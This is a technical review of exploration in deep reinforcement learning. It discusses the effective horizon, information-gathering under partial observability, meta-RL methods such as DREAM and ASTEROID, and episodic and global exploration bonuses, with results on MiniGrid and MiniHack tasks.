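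Covering length would not have revealed these differences. For KeyCorridorS3R3, the bound on covering length, which Laidlaw and colleagues count in episodes rather than steps, is about $6 \times 10^{25}$. Seeing everything in that task would take impractically long, but the agent only has to find a key, a door and an object.

### How well the effective horizon predicts training time

To compare the effective horizon with older measures, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded how many steps PPO and DQN took to find an optimal policy. They used the median of five runs and the better of two settings for each algorithm. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 of the 155 tasks and DQN in 117.

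The table gives the rank correlation between each prediction of how much training a task needs and the measured amount, where 1 means the predicted order of the tasks is exactly right. It also gives the median error as a factor, so 10 means half the predictions were within a factor of ten of the measured amount. Both figures cover only the tasks the algorithm solved.

| Prediction based on | Correlation, PPO | Correlation, DQN | Typical error, PPO | Typical error, DQN |
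|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 0.15 | $7\times10^{10}$ | $6\times10^{10}$ |
| Covering length | 0.35 | 0.27 | 6 million | 4 million |
| Planning window | 0.69 | 0.58 | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| R-max bound | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20 | 31 |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 | 67 |
| The other algorithm's measured time | 0.77 | 0.77 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The effective horizon ranks the tasks by difficulty for PPO about as well as DQN's training times do. The R-max bound has a smaller typical error, but it barely distinguishes easy tasks from hard ones.

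The effective horizon has a smaller advantage on the simpler question of whether the algorithm will succeed within five million steps. For PPO, it predicts 86% of tasks correctly, against 75% for the planning window. For DQN, it also predicts 86% correctly, but covering length and the planning window both reach 85%, and always guessing "yes" would reach 75%.

The effective horizon comes from GORP, a much cruder learner than PPO or DQN, so its relevance to them isn't obvious. But GORP learns surprisingly well, and it found an optimal policy in fewer steps than DQN in more than half of the BRIDGE tasks. Laidlaw and colleagues also ran all three on seven full-length Atari games, which are too large to tabulate. GORP beat both PPO and DQN in two games and at least one of them in three more. This suggests that the short episodes in BRIDGE don't fully explain GORP's performance.

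### Shaped rewards

Designers often make sparse tasks easier by adding rewards for progress. The effective horizon can in principle predict whether this will help, but the covering length and the R-max bound can't, because they don't depend on the rewards. To test this, Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 reward-shaped versions of the 33 MiniGrid tasks. They used up to three measures of progress for each task: closeness to the goal (ignoring obstacles), the number of open doors, and the number of objects the agent has picked up at least once. At each step the agent receives the change in the measure as extra reward.

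Their figures don't fully support their conclusion that the effective horizon accurately captures the effect of shaping. The correlation between the predicted and measured change in training time is 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, and the planning window has a higher correlation for DQN, at 0.70. The effective horizon's predictions are typically off by a factor of 2.4 for PPO and 12 for DQN. Predicting no change is typically off by a factor of only 1.3 for PPO and 1.9 for DQN, so shaping usually made little difference in the tasks they compared.

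The comparison also includes only tasks that the algorithm solved both with and without shaping, so it excludes the most interesting cases, those the algorithm solved only with shaping.

### Noisy tasks

GORP memorises a sequence of actions, which works only if the same actions always lead to the same place. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to tasks with random outcomes in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*. They added "sticky actions" to the BRIDGE tasks, so that at each step the environment has a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. In more than half of these tasks, acting greedily on the random policy's values still gets at least 95% of the way from the worst possible return to the best.

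The learning algorithm for noisy tasks is SQIRL (shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning). It learns a policy for one time step after another, like GORP, but it trains a neural network where GORP takes averages:

1. To learn what to do at step $i$, play $m$ episodes, following the policies already learned for the earlier steps and acting at random from step $i$ on.
2. Train a network to predict the rest of the return from the state and action at step $i+k-1$. This estimates the random policy's values.
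3. Work backwards to step $i$ by training further networks, each of which assumes that the agent takes the best action at the next step.
4. At step $i$, take the action with the highest estimate.

The network can estimate values for states it has not seen before, so SQIRL doesn't have to return to exactly the same state again and again. In place of $m$, the stochastic effective horizon uses the smallest gap $\Delta_k$ between the best and second-best actions, with total rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

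$$\bar H = \min_k \left(k + \log_A \frac{1}{\Delta_k^2}\right)$$

The square is needed because distinguishing two noisy averages that differ by $\Delta$ takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ samples. The formula is cruder than the original definition when the search is shallow. In the sparse task with 20 steps, it gives 39 at $k=1$, while the original definition gives about 20. It falls to 20 only at $k=20$, when the exhaustive search covers the whole episode.

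SQIRL found a near-optimal policy in 85% of the noisy tasks where PPO and DQN both did, and in none where both failed. SQIRL explores purely at random until it has learned a step, so this result supports the explanation more strongly than a correlation would. Cleverer exploration is therefore unlikely to explain why PPO and DQN succeed on these tasks, since SQIRL matches them on most of them without it.

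### Tasks with a long effective horizon

If benchmarks are easy because their effective horizons are short, deep reinforcement learning should struggle on tasks chosen for long ones. *The Effective Horizon Challenge* (Laidlaw, Khalil and colleagues, 2025 workshop) presents a benchmark of 43 such tasks. They have small state spaces, short episodes, shaped rewards and deterministic transitions, all of which would normally suggest an easy task. PPO found an optimal policy in 8 of them (19%) and DQN in 12 (28%). In BRIDGE, PPO had solved 61% of the tasks and DQN 75%.

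Such tasks have small state spaces, so a tabular agent that explores like R-max could solve them in a modest number of steps. They are hard for agents that depend on random play to reveal the better action. They also show that shaped rewards don't guarantee an easy task, since a reward for apparent progress can make random play favour the wrong action.

### What changes when the agent can't see everything

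All of this theory assumes that the agent observes the full state. Laidlaw and colleagues calculated the MiniGrid values from tables of complete states, so the effective horizons above are for fully observed tasks. The training details for PPO and DQN specify a fully connected network for MiniGrid but not whether its input was the usual 7 by 7 view or the whole grid. MiniGrid allows either, and the Farama Foundation's *Action Bonus* reference page lists a wrapper that replaces the agent's view with the full grid.

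Restricting the agent's view does not change how many steps GORP needs on the MiniGrid tasks in BRIDGE, because the start and layout are the same in every episode and GORP memorises actions without using observations. A narrow view can still hurt PPO or DQN, because a network that receives only the current view has to respond in the same way to two places that look alike. This makes the policy harder to represent, but random actions are as likely to find the reward as before. Hiding part of a fixed maze is therefore not enough to make directed exploration necessary.

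Redrawing the layout in each episode is a bigger change, because GORP's memorised plan no longer leads to the same situation each time. SQIRL can handle a random starting state, but only if the agent can observe it. If the goal is hidden, the agent has to act on its belief about where the goal is, and random play may no longer rank its options correctly.

In the corridor task, an agent that acts greedily on the values of random play searches systematically, provided it remembers which corridors it has checked. Suppose there are four corridors of ten cells and the agent is $x$ cells into one of them. If it has not checked any corridor yet, random play needs on average $700 - x^2$ more steps to find the goal, so moving outwards looks better. If it knows that this corridor is empty, the average is $700 + 20x - x^2$, so moving back looks better. The greedy agent therefore walks each corridor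 to its end, comes back and tries a new one, which takes 40 steps on average. It needs memory because the right direction at the same cell depends on which corridors it has checked.

The method fails when the agent has to go out of its way to learn something. Random play doesn't depend on observations, so information never improves its average return. In Treasure Mountain, the agent can climb a mountain to see where the treasure is, but this doesn't help if it acts randomly afterwards. The values of random play therefore reflect the return lost by climbing but no benefit from the information. For GORP-style lookahead to show that climbing is worthwhile, it would have to extend from the first step of the climb until the agent has used the information, and the computation needed for exhaustive search grows exponentially with that number of steps.

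## What does partial observability change?

If something important is hidden and changes between episodes, even the best policy may have to take some actions only to gather information, though they earn no reward and bring it no closer to the goal. Random play gives such actions no credit, as in Treasure Mountain, so a learner has to discover their value some other way. Ordinary training often fails to discover it, even in very small tasks.

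### Actions that earn only information

Take the corridor task with two corridors of length $L$, and add a sign in a side passage, $s$ steps from the junction, that shows which corridor holds the goal. An agent that ignores the sign walks to the end of one corridor. Half the time it finds the goal there after $L$ steps, and otherwise it walks back and up the other corridor, which makes $3L$. The average is $2L$. An agent that reads the sign walks $s$ steps there, $s$ steps back and $L$ steps to the goal, so it always needs $2s + L$. Reading the sign is therefore better when

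$$2s + L < 2L, \quad \text{that is, when } 2s < L$$

With $L = 10$ and $s = 3$, the agent needs 16 steps if it reads the sign and an average of 20 if it doesn't. In MiniGrid the reward for success falls linearly with the number of steps, so the strategy that takes fewer steps on average also earns more reward on average, as long as the step limit is at least $3L$. With $K$ corridors, blind search takes $KL$ steps on average, and the sign is worth reading when $2s < (K-1)L$. With four corridors of ten cells, the sign is worth reading if it is at most 14 steps away.

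The trip to the sign brings no reward, and on average it leaves the agent's belief unchanged. The agent starts with a belief of one half for each corridor and ends up certain of one or the other, each with probability one half. It can then choose its corridor based on what it read, which cuts the expected walk from the junction from $2L$ to $L$ steps. The value of the information is therefore $L$ steps, and the detour to get it takes $2s$ steps. The information would have no value if the agent took the same corridor whatever it read.

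In the plain corridor task, the agent also gathers information as it searches, but it does so by walking towards places where the goal might be, so the same steps may earn the reward. The sign separates gathering information from earning the reward. Zintgraf and colleagues use the standard term Bayes-optimal for a policy that spends time gathering information if and only if doing so raises the expected total return.

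A deadline can make the sign much more valuable. If the episode ends between $L$ and $3L$ steps, an agent that searches blindly has time for only one corridor and succeeds half the time, however well it remembers where it has been. An agent that reads the sign always succeeds, provided the limit is at least $2s + L$. Suppose the sign is 6 steps away and $L$ is still 10. Without a deadline, the sign isn't worth reading, because reading it and then walking to the goal takes 22 steps, while blind search takes 20 on average. With a limit of 25 steps, reading the sign raises the success rate from 50% to 100%. With a limit of 20, an agent that reads it runs out of time before reaching the goal.

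### Why training can steer an agent away from the sign

These figures assume that the agent uses what it reads, and at the start of training it doesn't. Suppose that after reading the sign it takes the indicated corridor with probability $p$, and that if it takes the wrong one it walks to the end, comes back and takes the other. On average it needs

$$2s + pL + (1-p)\,3L$$

steps, which is less than $2L$ only if $p > \tfrac{1}{2} + s/L$. With $L = 10$ and $s = 3$, the agent has to follow the sign more than 80% of the time before reading it is better than ignoring it. At $p = \tfrac12$, where an untrained policy starts, reading costs 26 steps against 20. Learning from reward therefore makes trips to the sign rarer, and the agent needs those trips to learn what the sign means.

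A deadline reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, with a step limit between $2s+L$ and $3L$, an agent that reads the sign succeeds with probability $p$ and one that ignores it succeeds half the time. At $p = \tfrac12$ both have the same expected reward, so the trip to the sign no longer lowers it, but doesn't raise it either. With MiniGrid's deduction for steps used and a limit of 25, the break-even $p$ rises back to about 0.75.

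Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) call this a chicken-and-egg problem in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*. They isolate it in a task with no maze. The agent first takes one of $A$ exploratory actions, only one of which reveals which problem it is in. It then takes a second action, which earns a reward only if it is the right one for that problem. In ordinary Q-learning, the value of the revealing action depends on what the agent does next, so it stays low until the agent has learned to use the information. Meanwhile, an epsilon-greedy agent tries the revealing action only about once in $A/\varepsilon$ episodes, or once in 80 with eight actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Q-learning eventually solves the task, but it needs far more samples than a method that learns exploration and exploitation separately.

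Norman and Clune (2023) argue in *First-Explore, then Exploit* that in some tasks training never escapes a policy that doesn't explore. They tested RL², which trains a single network with memory to maximize total reward over a series of episodes in the same environment. One task is a set of slot machines in which the first always pays 0.5 and the others pay 0 on average, though some pay much more. To do well, the agent must give up the safe 0.5 for a while, then reliably return to the best machine it found. In four of five training runs, RL² learned to play only the safe machine and collected exactly 50 over 100 plays. When Norman and Clune cut the safe payment to zero, RL² learned to explore and did well, even though less reward was available. So the safe reward had kept the agent from learning to explore.

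### Training exploration and exploitation separately

If the two skills block each other, one remedy is to train each on its own signal. Liu and colleagues do this in an algorithm called DREAM. In their setting the agent gets one exploration episode, whose reward doesn't count, followed by episodes that do count in the same environment. Training works like this:

1. Each training problem has an identity number $\mu$. An encoder network turns the number into a summary $z$, and a penalty on the information in $z$ makes the encoder drop whatever the agent doesn't need for the task.
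2. A task policy learns to act with $z$ as an input. In the sign example, it would learn to walk to the right corridor without anyone having read the sign.
3. An exploration policy learns to make $z$ guessable from its own experience. Its reward at each step is
$$\log \frac{q(z \mid \tau_{t+1})}{q(z \mid \tau_t)} - c$$
where $\tau_t$ is everything it has observed up to step $t$, $q$ is a decoder network that guesses $z$, and $c$ is a small charge per step.
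4. At test time there is no identity number. The exploration policy runs for one episode, the decoder guesses $z$, and the task policy acts on the guess.

If $z$ only names the corridor, reading the sign raises the probability of the right answer from one half to one, which gives a reward of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The exploration policy receives this reward immediately, even if the task policy is still poor. Walking to the end of a corridor gives the same information but takes more steps if the sign is nearer.

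Liu and colleagues tested DREAM on a grid with four possible goals and four coloured buses. Each bus takes the agent close to one of the goals, and the destinations differ from problem to problem. An episode lasts 20 steps, and the agent receives a reward of −0.1 per step until it reaches the goal, which gives a reward of 1. In one version, the grid also has a map that reveals all the destinations when the agent touches it. DREAM learned to visit the map and then ride the right bus straight away. IMPORT and E-RL², which train exploration together with the task, never used the map or tried the buses, and scored no better than an agent that walks to the goal without exploring. In another version, the grid has grey buses that lead nowhere useful. DREAM ignored them, but without the penalty on $z$ it wasted its exploration on them.

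Thompson sampling, which draws one possibility from the belief and acts as if it were true, also fails here, even if the belief is exact. An agent that knows where the buses go has no reason to look at the map and simply rides one of them to the goal. A Thompson sampling agent guesses the destinations and acts as if it knew them, so it never looks at the map either.

DREAM has two limitations. It needs to know during training which problem the agent is in, and it gathers information in an episode where steps carry no penalty, so it never has to decide whether a detour is worth the extra steps.

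Norman and Clune's method, First-Explore, needs no identity numbers. It trains two policies. The exploit policy learns to get a high return in a single episode, given the record of earlier exploration. The explore policy learns to produce episodes that raise the exploit policy's return once they are added to that record. After training, a search over the number of exploration episodes finds the best point to switch from exploring to exploiting. Some of the circularity remains, because training the explore policy still depends on how well the exploit policy uses its discoveries. But the explore policy is no longer penalized for giving up reward, as RL² was when it learned to favor the safe machine.

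In the Dark Treasure Rooms grid world, the agent sees only its own coordinates, and each environment has several cells with rewards drawn uniformly from −4 to 2. A new reward cell is worth −1 on average. One in three is positive, with an average reward of 1, so a discovery adds about a third of a point to each later episode in which the agent returns to its good finds. The agent has to do this in more than three later episodes to make up for the average loss from the discovery. If it returned only a quarter of the time, it would need more than twelve later episodes, but a series has only ten episodes in total.

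| Method | Average total reward over ten episodes |
|---|---|
| First-Explore | 2.0 |
| RL² | 0.2 |
| VariBAD | 0.2 |
| HyperX (VariBAD with exploration bonuses) | −0.2 |
| Random actions | −5.5 |

RL² and VariBAD learned to stand almost still. First-Explore explored for two episodes and then exploited, and it beat the score of 1.78 achieved by a hand-written policy that explores optimally for one episode and then exploits optimally. When rewards ranged from 0 to 2, so that entering a new cell never gave a negative reward, the other methods moved around and did reasonably well.

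First-Explore switches between its explore and exploit policies only between episodes, so it doesn't help when the agent must read a sign and use it within one episode. Its explore policy also learns only to improve the next exploit episode. Norman and Clune acknowledge that a series of explorations chosen this way may not be the best series, and that an explore policy that ignores penalties could be dangerous outside a simulator.

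### Novelty of position and belief

Another remedy is to keep a single policy and add an exploration bonus. When part of the state is hidden, it matters a great deal what counts as new. Zintgraf and colleagues tested this in a grid of three rooms joined by narrow corridors. The agent starts in the middle room, sees only its own position and has 50 steps. Three hidden goals give rewards of 1, 10 and 100 for each step the agent spends on them, and every other step gives a reward of −0.1. The second goal becomes available only after the agent has reached the first, and the third only after the second. The first and third goals are in the middle room, and the second is in an outer room, on the same side as the first.

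| Training | Where the agent ends up |
|---|---|
| VariBAD, no bonus | Stays at the first goal |
| VariBAD, bonus for unfamiliar positions | Stays at the second goal |
| HyperX, which includes a bonus for unfamiliar combinations of position and belief | Reaches the third goal |

The agent has to go back to the middle room for the third goal, but by then it has visited that room thousands of times in training, so a bonus on position gives it almost nothing for returning. Its belief is new, though, because it has just found the second goal, so a bonus on position and belief together is high again. The experiment had only three runs per method, but the explanation fits a second result. In the running-robot task, the average return was 824 with a bonus on the combination, 639 with a bonus on position alone, and −3.6 with a bonus on belief alone. With the position bonus, an agent that had run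 the wrong way came back to the middle and stopped there.

The position-and-belief bonus depends on how good the beliefs are. VariBAD's beliefs mean little early in training, so HyperX also needs its second bonus, which rewards reaching situations that the belief model predicts badly. On Treasure Mountain, the agent never learned to climb with only the position-and-belief bonus, but it learned to climb about 70% of the time with only the prediction-error bonus.

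HyperX still failed in Dark Treasure Rooms. Norman and Clune attribute this to its bonuses fading during training, so that the original reward, which penalizes exploration in this environment, dominates. A bonus can lead the agent to information, but the agent must learn to use that information to earn reward before the bonus fades.

### Memory and exploration are separate requirements

An agent that scores badly in a partially observable maze may have failed to find the information or failed to remember it. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, varied exploration and memory independently. In one task, MiniGrid's MemoryS13, the agent passes an object near the start and later must choose the matching side at a junction. Guessing succeeds 50% of the time. They cut the view from 7 by 7 cells to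 3 by 3, so that the agent had to go and look at the object. They trained five networks with memory and one without, with PPO, using ten runs of 20 million steps for each. Half of the table shows results from training with E3B, a bonus for observations unlike the earlier ones in the same episode.

| Network | 3×3 view, no bonus | 3×3 view, E3B | 7×7 view, no bonus | 7×7 view, E3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
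| GRU | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| LSTM | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| RetNet | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| No memory | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

With the narrow view, the GRU, LSTM and RetNet agents could have remembered the object, but without a bonus they did no better than guessing. With the bonus they nearly solved the task. The agent without memory stayed at or below chance in every column. Two other networks learned the task fairly often without a bonus, so the need for a bonus depends on the network as well as the task. Mamba-2's drop from 0.86 to 0.76 is within the noise.

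The bonus raised the scores of the three weaker networks even with the wide view, where the object is easy to see, so it must do more than send the agent to look at the object. Perhaps it also gets the agent to the junction more often, which gives the network more chances to learn what to remember.

Another of their tasks, MysteryPath, requires much more memory. The agent has to find an invisible path, and a wrong step puts it back at the start. E3B raised the success of RetNet from 0.16 to 0.56 and that of GatedDeltaNet from 0.17 to 0.63, but the GRU gained only 0.04, presumably because it couldn't remember the path it had found. The bonus made almost no difference in a third task, where the agent hears ten symbols and repeats them in reverse, because there is nothing to look for.

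MysteryPath also shows that a small penalty can stop an agent from exploring. Malegaonkar and colleagues added a penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path. A perfect agent never steps off the path, so the best policy stays the same. Without a bonus, every network's success rate fell to zero, and the agents learned to stay on cells they knew were safe until time ran out. With either of the two bonuses tested, RetNet and GatedDeltaNet recovered to success rates between 0.55 and 0.59, even though one bonus was only about a third the size of the penalty.

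### Learning to search from a teacher that knows the answer

In a simulator, it is easy to build a teacher that sees the hidden state, such as a shortest-path planner that knows where the goal is. Copying it directly doesn't teach an agent to search. *Learning to Explore in POMDPs with Informational Rewards* (Xie, Bhamidipaty et al., 2024) gives the example of a driver who knows the state of every road and takes the best route at once, whereas an ordinary driver should first check the traffic report. In the corridor task, a teacher like this walks straight to the goal without searching.

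*Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (Poddar, Bao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ASTEROID, a method that lets a student learn to search from such a teacher. The student first acts in a task on its own, building up a history of mostly failed attempts. The teacher then solves the same task from a fresh start, and the student learns to predict the teacher's actions given its own history. The process repeats, with the student practising for one more episode each round.

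Poddar and colleagues explain this with three doors, one of which is correct. With no history to go on, the student picks a door at random and is right one time in three. If it tries door A and fails, the correct door is B in half of the training tasks that match this history and C in the other half. The teacher's actions are therefore split evenly between B and C, and the student learns to pick each half the time. After A and B have both failed, the teacher always goes to C, so the student does too. Because the teacher's actions follow the belief about which door is correct, the student learns Thompson sampling without calculating that belief. Poddar and colleagues prove this under assumptions that include perfect training on the histories the student meets.

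The student has to copy whole trajectories. The standard alternative, DAgger, asks the teacher for the right action at every step the student takes. In the two-corridor task without the sign, when the student is partway up a corridor, the teacher's advice is "go on" if the goal is there and "go back" if it isn't. These are equally likely until the student has checked a corridor, so a student that copies the advice does a random walk and takes $L^2$ steps on average to reach a dead end. If the goal isn't there, the student can tell from its history that the goal is in the other corridor and walks straight to it, which adds $L$ steps on average. The total is $L^2 + L$, or 110 steps when $L = 10$, while a student that commits to one corridor takes 20 on average.

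The grid-world tests use Darkroom, a square grid of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 cells with a hidden goal. The goal stays in place over a series of episodes, and the agent starts each one in the corner. Training used ten rounds of 1,000 trajectories, with some goal positions held out for testing, and the agent then had 40 episodes of 100 steps. On the largest grid, which has 625 cells, checking every cell takes at least seven episodes. ASTEROID outperformed every method it was compared with on the grid tasks, and came close to the teacher's performance once it had found the goal. Reinforcement learning methods were competitive on the 5 by 5 grid but fell far behind in some of the longer tasks. Over all eleven environments, which include robot tasks, ASTEROID achieved about twice the return of the other methods for the same amount of exploration at test time.

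In a related task, the agent needs a key to open a door. One trained agent found the door first and got nothing. Two episodes later, it found the key and went straight back to the door.

But ASTEROID can only learn to look in places where the teacher would go. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that if the information lies elsewhere, the student can't reduce its uncertainty. The sign is such a case, since a teacher that knows the right corridor never makes the detour. A student that happened to see the sign could learn to use it, because the teacher always acts the same way after that history. But training wouldn't lead the student to the sign, so it would search the corridors blindly, taking $2L$ steps on average, when reading the sign first might take only $2s + L$.

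PROBE, a method from Xie and colleagues, extends DREAM to tasks where the agent must gather information and use it in the same episode, and where the hidden state may change during it. To give the agent a reason to seek information, PROBE adds a bonus to the ordinary reward for each observation that improves the agent's guess about the task-relevant part of the hidden state. If the hidden state isn't available even in training, PROBE can use the rest of the episode as a substitute, since what happens later often reveals what was true earlier. PROBE roughly matched earlier methods on tasks that need little exploration and did much better on tasks that need more complex strategies. Xie and colleagues usually keep the weight of the bonus constant, although they note that reducing it to zero would in principle leave the final objective unbiased. If a constant weight is too high, the agent could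 learn to walk to a sign and read it even when the information isn't worth the extra steps.

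## Which directed methods work in grid worlds, and why?

Most recent directed agents in grid worlds use an ordinary learning algorithm, such as PPO, with an exploration bonus added to the task's reward. At each step the agent learns from $r + \beta b$, where $r$ is the task's reward, $b$ is the bonus and $\beta$ is a weight that the designer sets. A global bonus rewards the agent for finding things that are new compared with all of its training, and an episodic bonus for things that are new in the current episode. In mazes that change every episode, nearly all the bonuses that work have an episodic part, although researchers first added it only to stop agents from pacing back and forth.

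### What each bonus pays for

The simplest bonus uses visit counts. If $N(s)$ is the number of times the agent has visited state $s$ in all of training, the global count bonus is

$$b = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

so the first visit pays 1 and the hundredth pays 0.1. Replacing $N$ with $N_e$, the number of visits in the current episode, makes the bonus episodic. Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, got better results from a blunter episodic version, which pays 1 for the first visit in each episode and nothing for later ones.

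Counts are useless if the agent almost never sees the same state twice. Random network distillation (RND) replaces them with a prediction error. A fixed network $\bar f$ with random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network $f$ learns to reproduce them:

$$b = \lVert f(s) - \bar f(s) \rVert^2$$

The error is small for observations like those $f$ has trained on and large for unfamiliar ones. Since $f$ keeps training from one episode to the next, the bonus is global.

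Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, paid the agent for actions that change its situation a lot. For a move from $s$ to $s'$,

$$b = \frac{\lVert \phi(s') - \phi(s) \rVert}{\sqrt{N_e(s')}}$$

where $\phi$ is an embedding, a list of numbers that a network computes from the observation. Part of the network's training is to work out which action led from one observation to the next, so it has little reason to represent things the agent can't affect. The only novelty measure here is the episodic count. Without it, the agent went back and forth between two states and visited at most ten different states per episode in a 12-room maze. With it, the agent visited about 100.

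NovelD has both parts. Zhang, Xu and colleagues, in *NovelD* (2021), take the RND error as a novelty score $n$ and pay for the increase in it:

$$b = \max\big(n(s') - \alpha\, n(s),\; 0\big) \quad \text{if this is the first visit to } s' \text{ in the episode, otherwise } 0$$

Zhang and colleagues got the best results with $\alpha = 0.5$. NovelD's bonus is large where the agent steps from familiar ground into unfamiliar ground. With plain novelty scores, many small bonuses on a long familiar path can add up to more than one large bonus beyond it. In one of their examples, a trip inside the explored region receives 3.5 units of RND bonus and a trip that leaves it receives 3.4. NovelD with $\alpha = 1$ gives the same trips 0 and 1.9, respectively.

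The effect also shows up in training. Zhang and colleagues trained agents in four corridors of 40, 10, 30 and 10 cells with only the bonus as reward, and measured how evenly the visits were spread, on a scale where 2 is perfectly even. NovelD scored 1.96, a global count bonus 1.06 and RND 0.24.

E3B is an episodic count for states that never repeat exactly. Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, compare the current embedding with all the earlier ones in the episode:

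$$b = \phi(s_t)^\top C^{-1} \phi(s_t), \qquad C = \sum_{i<t} \phi(s_i)\phi(s_i)^\top + \lambda I$$

If every state had its own coordinate, $C$ would hold the visit counts, and the bonus for a state with $n$ earlier visits would be $1/(n+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the bonus is 10 for a new state and 0.91 for a state the agent has seen once. A state that partly resembles earlier ones gets a bonus in between.

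These bonuses depend on what the agent sees when it arrives in a state. Random curiosity with general value functions (RC-GVF) also takes into account what comes next. *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* (Ramesh, Kirsch and colleagues, 2022) again uses random features of each observation, but trains two or more networks to predict the discounted sum of those features over the coming steps. For each feature, the prediction error is multiplied by the disagreement between the networks, and the bonus is the sum of these products. If the discount factor is zero, the networks predict the same target as in RND. The bonus is global because the networks learn throughout training, though they also receive the history of the current episode.

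Ramesh and colleagues show the benefit of looking ahead in a "diabolical lock", a relative of the deep-sea grid with 100 columns. Only one of ten actions is right in each state, every right action before the last gives a reward of −0.01, and a single mistake puts the agent in a dead row for the rest of the episode. A random policy would reach the end with probability $10^{-100}$. RC-GVF reached it in all ten runs within 20 million steps, while RND got to column 46 on average. After a mistake, the agent's future is easy to predict and earns almost no bonus, so the agent learns to stay on the right path.

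The most recent of these bonuses measures novelty in steps. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance*, define the distance from state $x$ to state $y$ as

$$d(x,y) = -\log \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{H(x,y)}\right]$$

where $H(x,y)$ is the number of steps the current policy takes to get from $x$ to $y$. If it always takes ten steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, the distance is about 0.10. A network learns these distances by telling pairs of states from the same trajectory apart from random pairs. The bonus, called ETD, is the distance from the nearest earlier state in the episode, $\min_k d(s_k, s_t)$, so it is purely episodic and a state the agent has already visited pays nothing. Softer versions, such as the distance to the tenth-nearest state, worked less well.

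### Global or episodic

Henaff and colleagues (2023) explain when each kind of bonus fails. Suppose there are $M$ corridors that each take $T$ steps to cross, the reward is always at the end of the same one, and an episode lasts $T$ steps. Every corridor earns the same episodic bonus, so an agent that has settled on one has no reason to try another, and the chance that it settled on the right one is $1/M$. A global bonus shrinks as the agent revisits cells across episodes. After 100 walks through the first corridor, each cell there gives a bonus of 0.1, while each cell in an unvisited corridor still gives 1, so the agent tries other corridors until it finds the reward.

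The global count bonus earned an average reward of 0.96 and the episodic count bonus 0.10 on a fixed map with several dead ends in MiniHack, a library of small tasks built on the game NetHack. Results varied widely from run to run.

The opposite failure occurs when the map changes. In another MiniHack task, the agent has to pass through six rooms with lava walls, and touching the lava ends the episode. Henaff and colleagues counted visits to each position and varied the number of training maps. Without a bonus, the agent earned almost no reward.

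| Number of maps | Global bonus | Episodic bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Unlimited | 0.00 | 0.87 |

A position that didn't lead to the goal in earlier maps may contain it in the next one, but by then the global bonus there has run out.

A global bonus can still work when maps change between episodes, however. When Henaff and colleagues counted the game's text messages instead of positions, the global bonus earned 0.99 on unlimited maps and the episodic one 0.59. The message "The door opens!" signals progress on every map, so what the agent learns about it in one episode is still useful in the next. A global bonus works if the things it counts keep their value between episodes, but if their value changes, the agent needs an episodic one.

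An episodic bonus suits the corridor task because the goal moves every episode. Suppose there are four corridors of ten cells and a limit of 70 steps. A first-visit bonus rewards the agent once per episode for each of the 40 cells, and the agent can collect all 40 rewards only by walking each corridor to its end once, which is a systematic search. A global count bonus doesn't discourage re-entering an empty corridor. After 10,000 visits to every cell, the bonus is about 0.01 per cell in both checked and unchecked corridors.

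To follow an episodic bonus, the agent has to remember where it has been. Jiang and colleagues point out that rewards based on the episode's history make a task partially observable even if it wasn't before.

Designers often don't know in advance whether a task needs a global or an episodic bonus. Henaff and colleagues found that multiplying the two did well in all four of their test cases, with average rewards between 0.83 and 0.99. On 16 harder MiniHack tasks, multiplying E3B by RND or by NovelD's novelty term clearly improved the median score over E3B alone, but adding them made no real difference. A global bonus shrinks during training and an episodic one doesn't. If two cells have global bonuses of 0.01 and 0.1, adding an episodic bonus of 1 to each gives 1.01 and 1.1, which are almost equal, while multiplying keeps the tenfold difference. However, in Habitat, a simulator of realistic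 indoor spaces, the product beat the global bonuses but not E3B alone.

### MultiRoom, KeyCorridor and ObstructedMaze

Researchers usually test these methods on three families of MiniGrid tasks: MultiRoom, KeyCorridor and ObstructedMaze. In KeyCorridor and ObstructedMaze, the agent has to unlock a door to reach an object. In ObstructedMaze, the keys are inside boxes, and balls block the doors in the harder versions. The layout changes every episode in all three families.

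Jiang and colleagues compared ETD with seven earlier bonuses on eight of the hardest MiniGrid tasks, including MultiRoom with six rooms, the largest KeyCorridor and five versions of ObstructedMaze. All agents used PPO and a network with memory, and each result is the average of five runs.

- Plain PPO failed to learn, which fits the enormous random-search bound for the six-room MultiRoom.
- RND, the purely global method, had almost no effect.
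- Episodic first-visit counts alone did fairly well on some maps but fell well short of NovelD.
- E3B and two other purely episodic methods did fairly well.
- NovelD was the strongest of the earlier methods.
- ETD came out ahead overall. On the full ObstructedMaze it was close to optimal within 20 million steps and needed about half as many as NovelD.

Progress on these tasks has been fast. In 2020, Raileanu and Rocktäschel compared five methods, and only RIDE solved the hardest tasks they tried. On some of those tasks, the other four earned no reward in more than 100 million steps. A year later, NovelD solved all of MiniGrid's static tasks within 120 million steps, while every competing method scored zero on half of the static tasks that Zhang and colleagues tested. Comparisons between papers are rough because the base learners and the amount of tuning differ.

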